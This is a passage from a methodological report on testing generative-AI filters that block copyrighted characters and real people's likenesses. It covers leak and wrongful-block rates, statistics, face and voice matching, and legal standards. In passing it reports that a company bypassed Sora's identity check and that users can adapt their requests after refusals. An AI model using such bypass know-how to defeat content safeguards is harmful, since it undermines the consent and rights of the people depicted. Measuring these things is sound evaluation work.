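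A 15-point threshold is a problem for developers and users because most people who look at the picture see an ordinary mouse, and a filter that meets this standard will refuse many pictures like it. Legal scholars, including Beebe, have similarly argued that courts in trademark cases should also consider the buyers who aren't confused. Beebe and colleagues also describe a feedback effect in which shoppers become less careful when courts ban names that confuse only a few people, so that even weaker similarities start to mislead them. Filters could have a comparable effect. If generators refused to draw any mouse with round ears, people would see fewer such mice that weren't Mickey, and more people might name him in the next survey.

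The alternative is a three-way verdict that separates clear from borderline cases, as the target sheet does, but uses two cut-offs in points of net recognition. Suppose images with at least 75 points count as clear, those with 25 to 74 as borderline, and the rest as not showing the character. Of the 650 delivered images, 22 are then clear, 96 are borderline, and 532 count as not showing the character. The leak rate is 2.2% if only clear images count as leaks and 11.8% if borderline ones do too.

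A developer can abuse this system by making the borderline class so wide that hardly anything counts as a clear miss. The tester therefore has to fix both cut-offs in advance, and should still name one threshold for the main result. If nobody has stated how bad each error is, 50 points is a reasonable choice because it treats the two as equally bad. The tester should separately count images that are borderline because it's unclear which version of Mickey they show, since more survey answers wouldn't settle that.

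The three-way verdict is the best option for most tests, particularly for a lawsuit. Even if the two sides never agree on a threshold, they can accept the same counts and argue only about the 96 borderline pictures.

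## How many requests to test and which rates to report

After setting the recognition threshold, the tester can count the missed outputs. A count of zero is the easiest to overstate. If 300 requests produce no missed outputs, the observed leak rate is 0%, but a filter that leaks on one request in 200 would still give that result about 22% of the time.

### What a count of zero means

If the leak rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of no missed outputs in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

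p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 requests this gives 0.99%. The answer is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading about operations with no complications. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the American judges' manual, gives the example of firearms examiners who correctly classified all 45 pairs of cartridge cases that came from different guns. Their true error rate could still have been as high as 6.5%.

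The 95% means that if many testers used this method, at least 95% of their bounds would be correct. It doesn't mean that this filter has a 95% probability of leaking less than 1% of the time. Schachtman's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* points out that other chapters of the same manual still make this mistake.

Ruling out a lower failure rate takes far more requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that it takes 299 clean results to rule out a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A plan that allows for one missed output needs 473 requests instead of 299 to rule out 1%. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because someone who finds a failure and keeps adding requests until the bound is low enough will pass bad filters too often.

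Unlike the bound on the leak rate, the bound on the miss rate depends on how many requests would have produced the character with the filter off. If only 120 of the 300 would have, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 2.5%. If none would have, finding no leaks is no evidence that the filter works. If a machine judged the images, the tester still has to allow for images of the character that it failed to recognize.

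For other counts, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval works the same way. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low has a 2.5% chance.

| Missed outputs in 300 requests | Leak rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–1.2% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.01–1.8% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.2–2.9% |
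| 15 | 5% | 2.8–8.1% |

The first row ends at 1.2% instead of 1% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. The usual formula of 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate doesn't work for counts this small. For 3 missed outputs, its lower limit would be below zero.

### Why 500 requests can be worth 135

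All these calculations assume independent requests, but requests for the same character tend to succeed or fail together. A generator that draws Pikachu well will draw him from many descriptions, and an image classifier that can't recognize an obscure game heroine will miss her in every request.

The within-character correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. At 0, the outcome of one request tells the tester nothing about the others for that character. At 1, they all have the same outcome. With m requests per character, the variance of the leak rate is larger than it would be for independent requests by a factor called the design effect:

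design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 characters, 10 requests each and a correlation of 0.3 between requests for the same character, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 500 requests carry about as much information as 135 independent ones (500 / 3.7). At a leak rate of 5%, the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

The table shows the effect of dividing the same 500 requests differently.

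| Characters | Requests each | Design effect | Equivalent independent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 15.7 | 32 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.7 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 227 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.3 | 385 |

Sending more requests for the same characters adds very little information. If the correlation between results for the same character is 0.3, sending 100 requests for each of the 50 characters, or 5,000 in total, would give as much information as 163 independent requests. Hoag and colleagues sent nine requests per entity, 1,809 in total, and don't report a correlation. If it were also 0.3, their requests would give as much information as about 530 independent ones.

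Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage made it three times as large. The usual corrections are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, a significance test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8–12%.

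A count of zero needs more care, because Kaur warns against putting the reduced number of requests into the exact formula. If none of the 500 requests leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.6% if the requests are independent, and 5.8% if each character's ten requests always have the same outcome, since the test then amounts to 50 observations. A beta-binomial model, which lets the leak rate vary from character to character, gives about 1.4% at a correlation of 0.3. Without any leaks, the tester can't estimate the correlation from this test, and has to take it from an earlier one or show the bound for several values.

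Whether to apply the design effect depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A studio that owns exactly 50 characters and tests all of them may want only their average rate. Differences between the characters then add no uncertainty, and the margin of error depends on how well the ten requests for each character represent the others that users might write. A claim about popular characters in general needs the design effect, because the tested characters are only a sample.

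Testers also have to state whether they counted requests or individual outputs. Kaur describes a safety result in which Anthropic's Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, and the published count doesn't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. An image test that generates several pictures per request can have the same problem.

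### Twenty attempts

Users can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the character and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting it at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

If the average leak rate is 1%, trying 20 different requests gives about an 18% chance of at least one leak. Repeating the same request 20 times may give a lower chance. A blocklist treats the same wording the same way every time, and a generator with a fixed random seed, as in the *InGuard* tests, will normally produce the same picture. An average of 1% could also mean that one request in 100 always leaks and the other 99 never do. Someone who picks one of those requests at random and repeats it 20 times has only a 1% chance of a leak. If one request in ten leaks 10% of the time and the rest never do, the chance is about 9%.

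A determined user can do better than 18%, because each refusal offers a clue about what to change. The best way to measure this is to count each user's whole series of attempts as one trial. If 200 people each get up to 20 attempts and 30 of them obtain the character, the success rate is 15%. Kaur likewise counts an expert attacker's hundred adaptive attempts as one trial.

To estimate the leak rate, testing a new request usually helps more than generating another picture from an old one. In one of Miller's examples, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third and sampling six cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of independent questions would halve it.

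### From test requests to real traffic

The average leak rate depends on the mix of requests the tester chooses. In the invented test below, a quarter of the requests name a character, a quarter describe one, and half are everyday requests.

| Request type | Leak rate | Share of the test | Share of traffic, general product | Share of traffic, fan-art product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2% | 25% | 5% | 40% |
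| Descriptions | 20% | 25% | 1% | 20% |
| Everyday requests | 0.5% | 50% | 94% | 40% |
| **Average leak rate** | | **5.75%** | **0.77%** | **5.0%** |

Each average is the sum of the leak rates, each multiplied by its share of traffic. For the general product, an average of 0.77% means 7,700 missed outputs per million requests. Descriptions make up 1% of the traffic but cause about a quarter of the missed outputs.

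Weighting also changes which requests contribute most to the uncertainty. If the 0.5% comes from 5 missed outputs in 1,000 everyday requests, its interval runs from 0.2% to 1.2%. That range alone could put the general product's average between about 0.5% and 1.4%, so a tester who wants a traffic rate should use mostly everyday requests, even though they rarely produce missed outputs.

Famous characters leak more often, so if users mostly ask for them, the leak rate in traffic will be higher than in a test split evenly between famous and less famous characters.

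Only the company has the logs needed to calculate these shares. An outsider can publish the rates by request type and show a few plausible mixes, but shouldn't present the test average as the rate users experience. Kaur explains that finding no failures in one set of requests doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be in another, unless something links the two. Kaur also compared two sets of harmful chatbot prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

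### Wrongful blocks

The tester needs to report a wrongful block rate alongside the leak and miss rates. The tester measures it with a harmless set, which contains requests that the filter should allow. For a filter that covers the Mickey Mouse of *Fantasia*, the set could have four groups.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Generic figures | A small grey mouse eating cheese |
| Public-domain versions | The 1928 Mickey at a ship's wheel |
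| Lookalikes | An original cartoon mouse in a wizard's robe and starry hat |
| Unlisted characters | A famous character that this filter doesn't cover |

Which requests belong in the set depends on the written policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image filters under changing rules, has five policies for intellectual property, including one for stock photos, one that tolerates parody and one for a cosplay site. Blocking a fan's drawing of Mario might be correct under the stock-photo policy but wrong under the cosplay-site policy. The tester should therefore publish the policy with the results.

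The wrongful block rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks, counting only requests whose unfiltered image was also harmless. Without the unfiltered images, some correct blocks may be counted as wrongful, because a harmless request can still produce a harmful image. In the wrongful refusal study by Cheng and colleagues, automated judges found harmful content in the images from 16.5–24.5% of the supposedly harmless copyright requests for four of the five systems tested.

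### *InGuard*'s results

*InGuard*, which Alibaba published in September 2026, reports both kinds of error for filters on five open generators. Of its 10,000 test requests, 2,499 name one of five controlled characters (Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob). The rest are sexual, gory or harmless, and the harmless ones include unlisted characters, companions and lookalikes.

When a request names a controlled character, *InGuard* tries to steer the picture away from that character rather than refuse the request for that reason alone. The researchers compared it with a conventional filter they built from a request classifier and an image classifier. The leak rates below are the shares of all requests that delivered a forbidden image. "Disturbed" means that the filter blocked a harmless request or changed the picture so that it no longer matched the request.

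| Generator | Forbidden images, no filter | Leak rate, conventional | Leak rate, *InGuard* | Disturbed, conventional | Disturbed, *InGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 52.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 55.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 43.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 51.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

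The two filters have almost the same leak rates on four of the generators, but *InGuard* disturbed less than half as many harmless requests. Part of that advantage may come from the settings, because the researchers compared complete systems without matching their thresholds. Dividing *InGuard*'s leak rates by the unfiltered rates gives approximate miss rates of 2.3–3.8%.

These figures combine characters with sexual and gory images, so they aren't miss rates for characters. The requests for controlled characters use the characters' names, so the test doesn't show how well *InGuard* handles indirect requests. The disturbance rate pools all the harmless requests, although a character filter is much more likely to block a lookalike than a landscape.

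The researchers do give separate baselines for the characters. With no filter, requests for Doraemon produced him 83–94% of the time, but requests for Elsa produced her only 22–67% of the time, depending on the generator. The labelling rules required a near-portrait match with the classic character and treated unclear cases as harmless. A looser threshold would have raised these baselines and probably the leak rates.

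### The trade-off as a curve

Most filters can be made stricter or looser, and a single pair of error rates describes only one setting. Running the same requests at several settings shows how much one error rate rises as the other falls.

| Filter setting | Wrongful block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 100% |
| Loose | 4% | 65% |
| Standard | 13% | 40% |
| Strict | 35% | 22% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |

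These points form a curve that falls steeply and then flattens when the miss rate is plotted against the wrongful-block rate. Moving from loose to standard lowers the miss rate by 25 percentage points and raises the wrongful-block rate by 9. Moving from standard to strict lowers the miss rate by another 18 points but raises the wrongful-block rate by 22. A better filter has a curve closer to the corner where both rates are zero. A filter that is only stricter than another may lie on the same curve.

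Cheng and colleagues plotted a similar graph for real products and found a strong link between avoiding forbidden images and refusing harmless requests (a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 is a perfect match). Their results for copyright, a category that covers more than characters, fit this pattern less closely.

| System | Harmless copyright requests refused | Forbidden copyright requests refused |
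|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.5% | 0% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 3% | 11.5% |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 5.5% | 34.5% |
| Imagen 3 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 47% | 72% |

Imagen 3 refused more harmless requests and fewer forbidden ones than DALL·E 3's developer interface, so a stricter or looser setting alone doesn't explain the difference. ChatGPT refused twice as many forbidden requests as the developer interface, but more than eight times as many harmless ones. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and each refusal rate is based on only 100 to 200 requests.

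A wrongful block rate from a difficult harmless set does not apply to ordinary traffic, where hardly any harmless requests resemble Mickey. If 1% of a million requests would produce the character, applying a 13% wrongful block rate to the other 99% would give about 129,000 wrongful blocks, but the true number might be a hundredth of that.

### A model results table

Published safety results often omit the exact number of failures or tests. Kaur reviewed nine documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave both. None of the documents gave enough information to account for some prompts being related.

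The tables below use the invented figures from the traffic example to show what a character test could report. The heading would read "Example Image 3.1, developer interface, standard filter setting, tested December 1–4, 2026; 100 characters; one image per request; recognition threshold of 50 points; rates corrected for judge error."

| Request type | Requests | Blocked | Missed outputs | Leak rate (95% interval) | Character images with filter off | Miss rate (95% interval) |
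|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and aliases | 500 | 410 | 10 | 2.0% (0.8–4.9%) | 400 | 2.5% (1.1–5.7%) |
| Descriptions and keywords | 500 | 165 | 100 | 20% (15–26%) | 250 | 40% (33–47%) |
| Everyday requests | 1,000 | 18 | 5 | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) | 20 | 25% (9–49%) |

| Harmless group | Requests | Blocked | Wrongful block rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic figures | 200 | 4 | 2% (0.5–5%) |
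| Public-domain versions | 200 | 60 | 30% (24–37%) |
| Lookalikes | 200 | 24 | 12% (8–17%) |
| Unlisted characters | 200 | 16 | 8% (5–13%) |

The intervals in the first two rows of the first table assume a within-character correlation of 0.3 and are calculated using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the limits above zero. The other intervals are exact binomial intervals, which treat the requests as independent. They would be too narrow if, for instance, most of the public-domain requests were for *Steamboat Willie*. For simplicity, none of the intervals includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which a real report would have to add.

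An outsider who can't switch the filter off would leave out the last two columns of the first table and call the figures in the second table "refusals of harmless requests". The separate rows matter more than any total, because the filter blocked 13% of all 800 harmless requests but nearly a third of the public-domain versions.

### Retesting after an update

A result applies only to the version and dates in its heading. Hoag and colleagues call their results a snapshot of March 2026 and warn that the filters may have changed since. Companies can change a filter without changing the product's version number. A tester who wants to follow a filter over time should therefore run a fixed set of requests on a schedule, perhaps monthly, and after every announced update.

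Sending the same requests to both versions makes a change easier to detect. Suppose an update cuts the missed outputs from 100 to 75 in the 500 requests that describe a character, an improvement of 5 percentage points. If the two versions had received different requests, the margin of error would be 4.7 points. With the same requests, the tester can compare the outcomes one by one. If 60 requests produced missed outputs on both versions, 40 only on the old one and 15 only on the new one, the margin falls to 2.9 points. Miller recommends this paired comparison for language models and gives a version that allows for related questions, which a character test would also need.

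Even so, small improvements in a good filter are hard to detect. Kaur calculates that a test using a separate set of requests for each version would need about 4,670 requests per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Each round also needs some new requests, in case the company has tuned the filter to the old ones. If the update includes a new generator, testers also have to measure the unfiltered baseline again. If the filter still missed 40% of the character images but the new generator drew the character from 350 of the 500 descriptions instead of 250, the leak rate would rise from 20% to 28%.

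## Testing filters for real people's faces and voices

A test of a likeness filter can use the same failure rates as a character test, but it checks for a real person instead of a character that a studio designed. The right to object to the use of the actor Daniel Craig's face belongs to Craig. If he consents, the filter should deliver a picture that it would otherwise have to block. Descriptions are less useful as test requests because a description of a face fits many people. In the Sony AI test, descriptions rarely produced celebrities.

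Requests can also point to a real person through a job, a famous event or an uploaded photograph, and the request set needs a separate group for each. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, report that ChatGPT refused to draw celebrities by name but usually produced a new picture of the person when given a photograph without a name. It still refused for some people, including Tom Hanks, and the researchers replaced them with other celebrities. Their final set of 100 contains only people ChatGPT drew, so it can't be used to calculate a leak rate.

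### Who counts as identifiable

In the United States, publicity rights come mainly from state law. California's Civil Code forbids knowingly using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. A photograph counts if the person is "readily identifiable", meaning that someone looking with the naked eye can reasonably determine that it shows the claimant. The rule doesn't require the person to be famous or a minimum percentage of viewers to recognize them. It also doesn't explicitly require the viewer to know the person already, so comparing the picture with the claimant may be enough. A survey that asks people to name a face from memory could therefore miss someone who is identifiable under the statute.

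The Ninth Circuit went beyond the statute in two cases about advertisements. In Midler v. Ford (1988), Ford's advertising agency hired one of Bette Midler's former backing singers to imitate her voice. The statute didn't apply because the advertisement used the backing singer's voice, not Midler's. But the court held that deliberately imitating a distinctive, widely known singing voice to sell a product violated California's common law.

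The advertisement in White v. Samsung (1992) showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the show Vanna White co-hosted. The court decided that the robot wasn't White's likeness under the statute, but let her common-law claim proceed because the advertisement evoked her identity. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that this gave celebrities control over anything that reminded the public of them.

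Midler supports counting an imitated voice as a likeness even if no recording of the person was used. White is harder to turn into a test because the robot had no human face and people identified Vanna White largely from the setting. A tester should count such pictures separately as evocations, because a filter that compares faces can't catch them. Since both cases involved advertising, neither establishes that every recognizable picture is unlawful. News reports and parody, for example, have considerable protection as free speech.

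### Laws on digital replicas

Newer laws deal with computer-generated likenesses directly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a readily identifiable voice, whether real or simulated. It also applies to anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission, which may not describe a general-purpose generator. California's rule on digital replicas of dead performers, in force since January 2025, applies only to "highly realistic" representations, so an instantly recognizable pencil caricature could fall outside it.

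The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would create a national right in a person's voice and likeness. It would require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown hadn't licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026), but both houses of Congress still had to pass it. The 2025 version covered only highly realistic replicas.

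Because of this wording, the judge should decide separately whether each output shows the person and whether it could pass for a real photograph or recording. For an American test, the target sheet should list the state as well as the country. It should also record whether the person is alive and what they have agreed to.

### How face matching works

A filter or a judge can compare the output with reference photographs of the person, as with pictures of a character. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), describes the four-step process.

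1. **Detect.** The software finds the face and aligns it to a standard position.
2. **Embed.** A neural network turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers.
3. **Compare.** The software calculates how similar this embedding is to one from a reference photograph.
4. **Apply a cut-off.** If the score reaches the cut-off, the software treats the two faces as the same person.

Many systems use cosine similarity for the third step. For embeddings *a* and *b*, it is

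similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more similar faces.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the cut-off. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below it. A false match can make a filter block an output wrongly, and a false non-match can make it miss an output it should block. Raising the cut-off reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

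A cut-off score applies only to the algorithm it was made for. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair 6,803.72 and another scored it 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match. An algorithm from 2014 scored the pair 0.562, which was too low to count as a match on that algorithm's scale.

NIST tests face-matching algorithms by fixing the false match rate and measuring how many true matches each one misses. The table uses *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary of the NIST results as of October 19, 2026, by Neurotechnology, a face-matching vendor. The median covers one algorithm per developer.

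| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border photos, head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
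| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and self-service kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithms are very accurate on good photographs, but the choice of algorithm matters much more when the pictures are poor.

These rates describe single comparisons, while a filter may compare each output with thousands of protected people. With 10,000 reference faces and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance that a picture of an invented person matches at least one face is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%. At a rate of 1 in a million, the chance is about 1%. This calculation assumes independent comparisons, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so a filter with many reference faces needs its own test for wrongful blocks.

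### Whether a match means that people recognize the face

Studies that use the same face-matching network, ArcFace, can set very different thresholds for a match. *LAFR* (2025), a paper on restoring damaged face pictures, calls 0.6 the conventional threshold. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of low-resolution faces, uses 0.356, which corresponds to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. A generated face that scores 0.45 would therefore count as the same person under only one of these thresholds.

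Neither cut-off comes from asking people whom they recognize. In *Peepers & Pixels*, ArcFace was far more accurate than people when the eyes were 10 to 30 pixels apart. At 5 pixels, it accepted only 18.8% of true matches, far fewer than people did. It could therefore easily miss a small face in the background of a generated picture. Grother adds that tiny images can produce high scores for two different people, and that people may do better than software on faces they know well.

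*AlignFace* (Huang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) compared face-matching networks with human judgments of altered faces. In the study, 78 people saw an original face and two edited versions, and chose the version more similar to the original. ArcFace and two other face-matching networks agreed with people's choices less often than general models trained on images and text. But the task measured similarity, and all the pictures in a comparison started from one person's face, so a network built to ignore small changes in appearance could do badly on it and still identify people correctly.

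Kramer and colleagues showed 115 people pictures of celebrities, gave the celebrity's name with each one, and asked whether it was a real photograph or a generated one. The answers were right 52% of the time, no better than chance. People who knew the celebrity's face very well detected about 29% of the generated pictures, compared with 34% for people who barely knew it. Knowing a face evidently doesn't lead people to reject a generated version of it. But because the question included the name, the experiment doesn't show how many people would have recognized the celebrity without it.

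None of these experiments compares a matcher's score with the share of acquaintances or fans who can name a generated face. A tester has to make that comparison with a graded set of outputs and a survey, as with characters. Until then, a match is evidence that a face resembles the reference photographs, but not that people would recognize it.

A tester can choose a provisional cut-off with the method in *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for studying the faces of people with rare diseases. *FaceKit* sets the cut-off so that 1% of comparisons among real photographs produce a false match, then applies it to generated faces. With the face-recognition model ArcFace, 0.17% of 4,746 generated faces reached the cut-off. For a likeness filter, the real photographs should show different people who all fit the protected person's description. Even then, the tester can't assume that the 1% rate holds for generated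 pictures.

The choice of reference photographs can also distort the score. *Meta-LoRA* (2025), a paper on generating pictures of a chosen person, warns that similarity scores rise artificially if the same photograph guides the generator and serves as the reference. A matching pose or gaze has the same effect. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the generator 24 photographs of each person and keeping another 24 for scoring, with near-duplicates removed. A filter test that uses uploaded photographs should also keep a separate set for scoring and remove near-duplicates.

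The photographs should also cover the ages at which the person might appear. Grother reports that one algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when their reference photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. A filter with only recent photographs of a former child star could miss pictures of the star as a child.

### Surveying people who know the person

Even a perfect likeness of a little-known actor gets a low score among all adults, just as a little-known character does. The survey therefore has to measure familiarity and report results both for people who know the actor and for everyone.

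Kramer and colleagues asked people to rate their familiarity with each face from 1 to 7. Ratings are quick to collect, but some people overestimate how well they know a face. A more reliable test is to show a real photograph without a name and ask who it is. Timing matters because someone who has just seen a good likeness may find the photograph easier to name, while someone who sees the photograph first will expect the same actor in the survey. One solution is to test familiarity a week or two before the survey, mixing the actor's photograph with those of several dozen other people.

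The control image should show an unknown person who fits a similar description, since many people might say "Dwayne Johnson" when they see any muscular, bald man in an action scene. The easiest way to make this image is to replace only the face.

In this invented example, 300 people see the test image and 300 see the control, and 120 in each group know the actor.

| Respondents | Name the actor in the test image | Name the actor in the control | Net recognition |
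|---|---|---|---|
| People who know the actor | 70% | 5% | 65 points |
| Everyone | 28% | 2% | 26 points |

The 65 points measure how good the likeness is, with a margin of about 9 points either way. The 26 points measure how many members of the public would recognize the actor. A threshold of 50 points would lead to opposite conclusions for the two rows, so the tester must say in advance which row it applies to.

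For a private person, the only possible respondents may be family, friends and colleagues. If 15 out of 20 acquaintances name the person, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 91%. Acquaintances may also guess why they were asked, so the picture should appear among similar pictures of strangers. A second group, who don't know the person, can compare the output with real photographs. This measures matching rather than recognition, but is close to what California's rule on photographs seems to require.

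### Voices

Voice matching follows the same steps as face matching, with recordings in place of photographs. The most useful evidence on cloned voices comes from *VIPBench*, in which Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The speakers were 100 public figures, and when a pair had two different speakers, they shared the same sex, age bracket and broad accent group.

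| Second recording | Listeners who heard the same speaker |
|---|---|
| The same speaker, another real recording | 69% |
| The same speaker, cloned voice | 59% |
| A different speaker, real recording | 26% |
| A different speaker, cloned voice | 27% |

If the different speakers serve as controls, the real recordings have a net score of 43 points and the clones 32, so the clones were about three-quarters as convincing. The result mostly measures how strangers compare voices, because in 78% of the judgments the listener couldn't pick the first speaker's name from a list of four. People who know the speaker might do better or worse.

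A model's accuracy at telling speakers apart was a poor guide to how well it predicted these judgments. One model with a 12% error rate predicted the listeners' answers as well as models with error rates below 2%. The best model explained 61% of the variation that any model could have explained. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason. It found that widely used voice embeddings capture mainly timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm, which an impressionist can imitate.

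A voice survey should have the test voice and the control say the same words, and avoid catchphrases, which can identify a speaker however the voice sounds. It should also cover several accents. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) asked listeners to rate clones of standard and accented speakers separately because embeddings showed weak accent differences or none.

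### Filters that depend on consent

Some video generators let people register their face and voice and decide who may use them. A tester should send the same request under each consent setting.

| Consent on record | Correct result | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| None | No likeness | Missed output if the likeness appears |
| All uses | Likeness | Wrongful block if the filter refuses |
| Some uses only | Likeness in those uses only | Missed outputs and wrongful blocks, separately |
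| Withdrawn | No likeness | Missed output, with the time since withdrawal |

The best-known example was the cameo feature in OpenAI's Sora app, which launched on September 30, 2025. Users recorded themselves, chose who could put them in videos and could later withdraw permission. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had bypassed the app's identity check within 24 hours. If an impostor can register someone else's face, the output filter may apply the consent record correctly and still let through an unauthorized likeness. The test should therefore separately measure how often false registrations succeed.

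The app also generated the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without his permission. In a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA in October 2025, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The same month, it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at the request of King's estate, after users made disrespectful ones. Sora's rules had allowed historical figures, so the King videos weren't filter failures.

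In February 2026, ByteDance suspended a Seedance 2.0 feature that could produce a person's voice from a photograph of their face. Tests with uploaded faces should therefore check the sound as well as the picture. These incidents show that consent systems can fail, but not how often, because the number of attempts is unknown.

### Differences between groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In 2019, NIST found these differences were much larger for false matches than for false non-matches. It attributes false non-matches mainly to poor photographs, such as underexposed ones of people with dark skin. False matches also occur with good photographs, for instance when an algorithm's training data included too few people from a group.

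Grother reports how often one algorithm, at a single cut-off, matched two different men aged 20 to 35. It did so about once in 24,000 comparisons for men born in Poland and about once in 1,550 for men born in Ghana. If a filter holds 100 reference faces from one of these groups, a picture of an invented man from the same group has a 0.4% chance of a false match for Poland and about a 6% chance for Ghana. Users who ask for pictures of young Ghanaian men would then be wrongly blocked far more often than users who ask for pictures of young Polish men.

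The harmless set should therefore include requests for invented people from every group the filter covers, and testers should calculate a separate wrongful block rate for each group. Setting a different cut-off for each group could reduce the gap, but the company would then have to sort people by ethnicity or origin.

Human judges can also weigh the features of the same face differently. Huang and colleagues found that White and Asian participants gave more weight to face shape and forehead height when comparing faces from their own group, and more weight to skin colour and cheek shape when comparing faces from the other group, so a labelling panel should include people from the protected person's group.

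### The privacy cost of reference faces

A filter that matches faces needs reference data for everyone it protects, so people who don't want a generator to use their face must first give the company that data. If the data leaks, they can't change their face as they would a password. Illinois generally requires companies to get a written release before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry.

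Storing only embeddings reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) shows that software can read attributes of a face from its embedding and generate an approximate picture. With a generator designed for faces, the reconstructions had an ArcFace similarity of 0.24 to the originals, too low to count as a match even at the 0.356 cut-off. Better generators may produce closer reconstructions.

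Testers can limit the data they collect by recruiting volunteers for tests that use uploaded photographs. The volunteers agree to take part in the study but leave permission switched off in the product, so any likeness it delivers is one the filter should have blocked. Volunteers are little use for tests that use names, because a generator has probably never learned what they look like. Those tests need public figures, and the tester should keep the outputs private and delete the reference data once the period for checking results ends.

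## Presenting the evaluation as expert evidence

If a lawsuit is likely, the tester has to keep everything used to produce the result until the case ends, including any reference photographs of real people, because the other side will want to check the work. A jury in an American federal court may still never hear the result, because the court first decides, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whether the expert presenting it used a reliable method.

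### What Rule 702 requires

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a qualified expert may give an opinion if it helps the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets these conditions.

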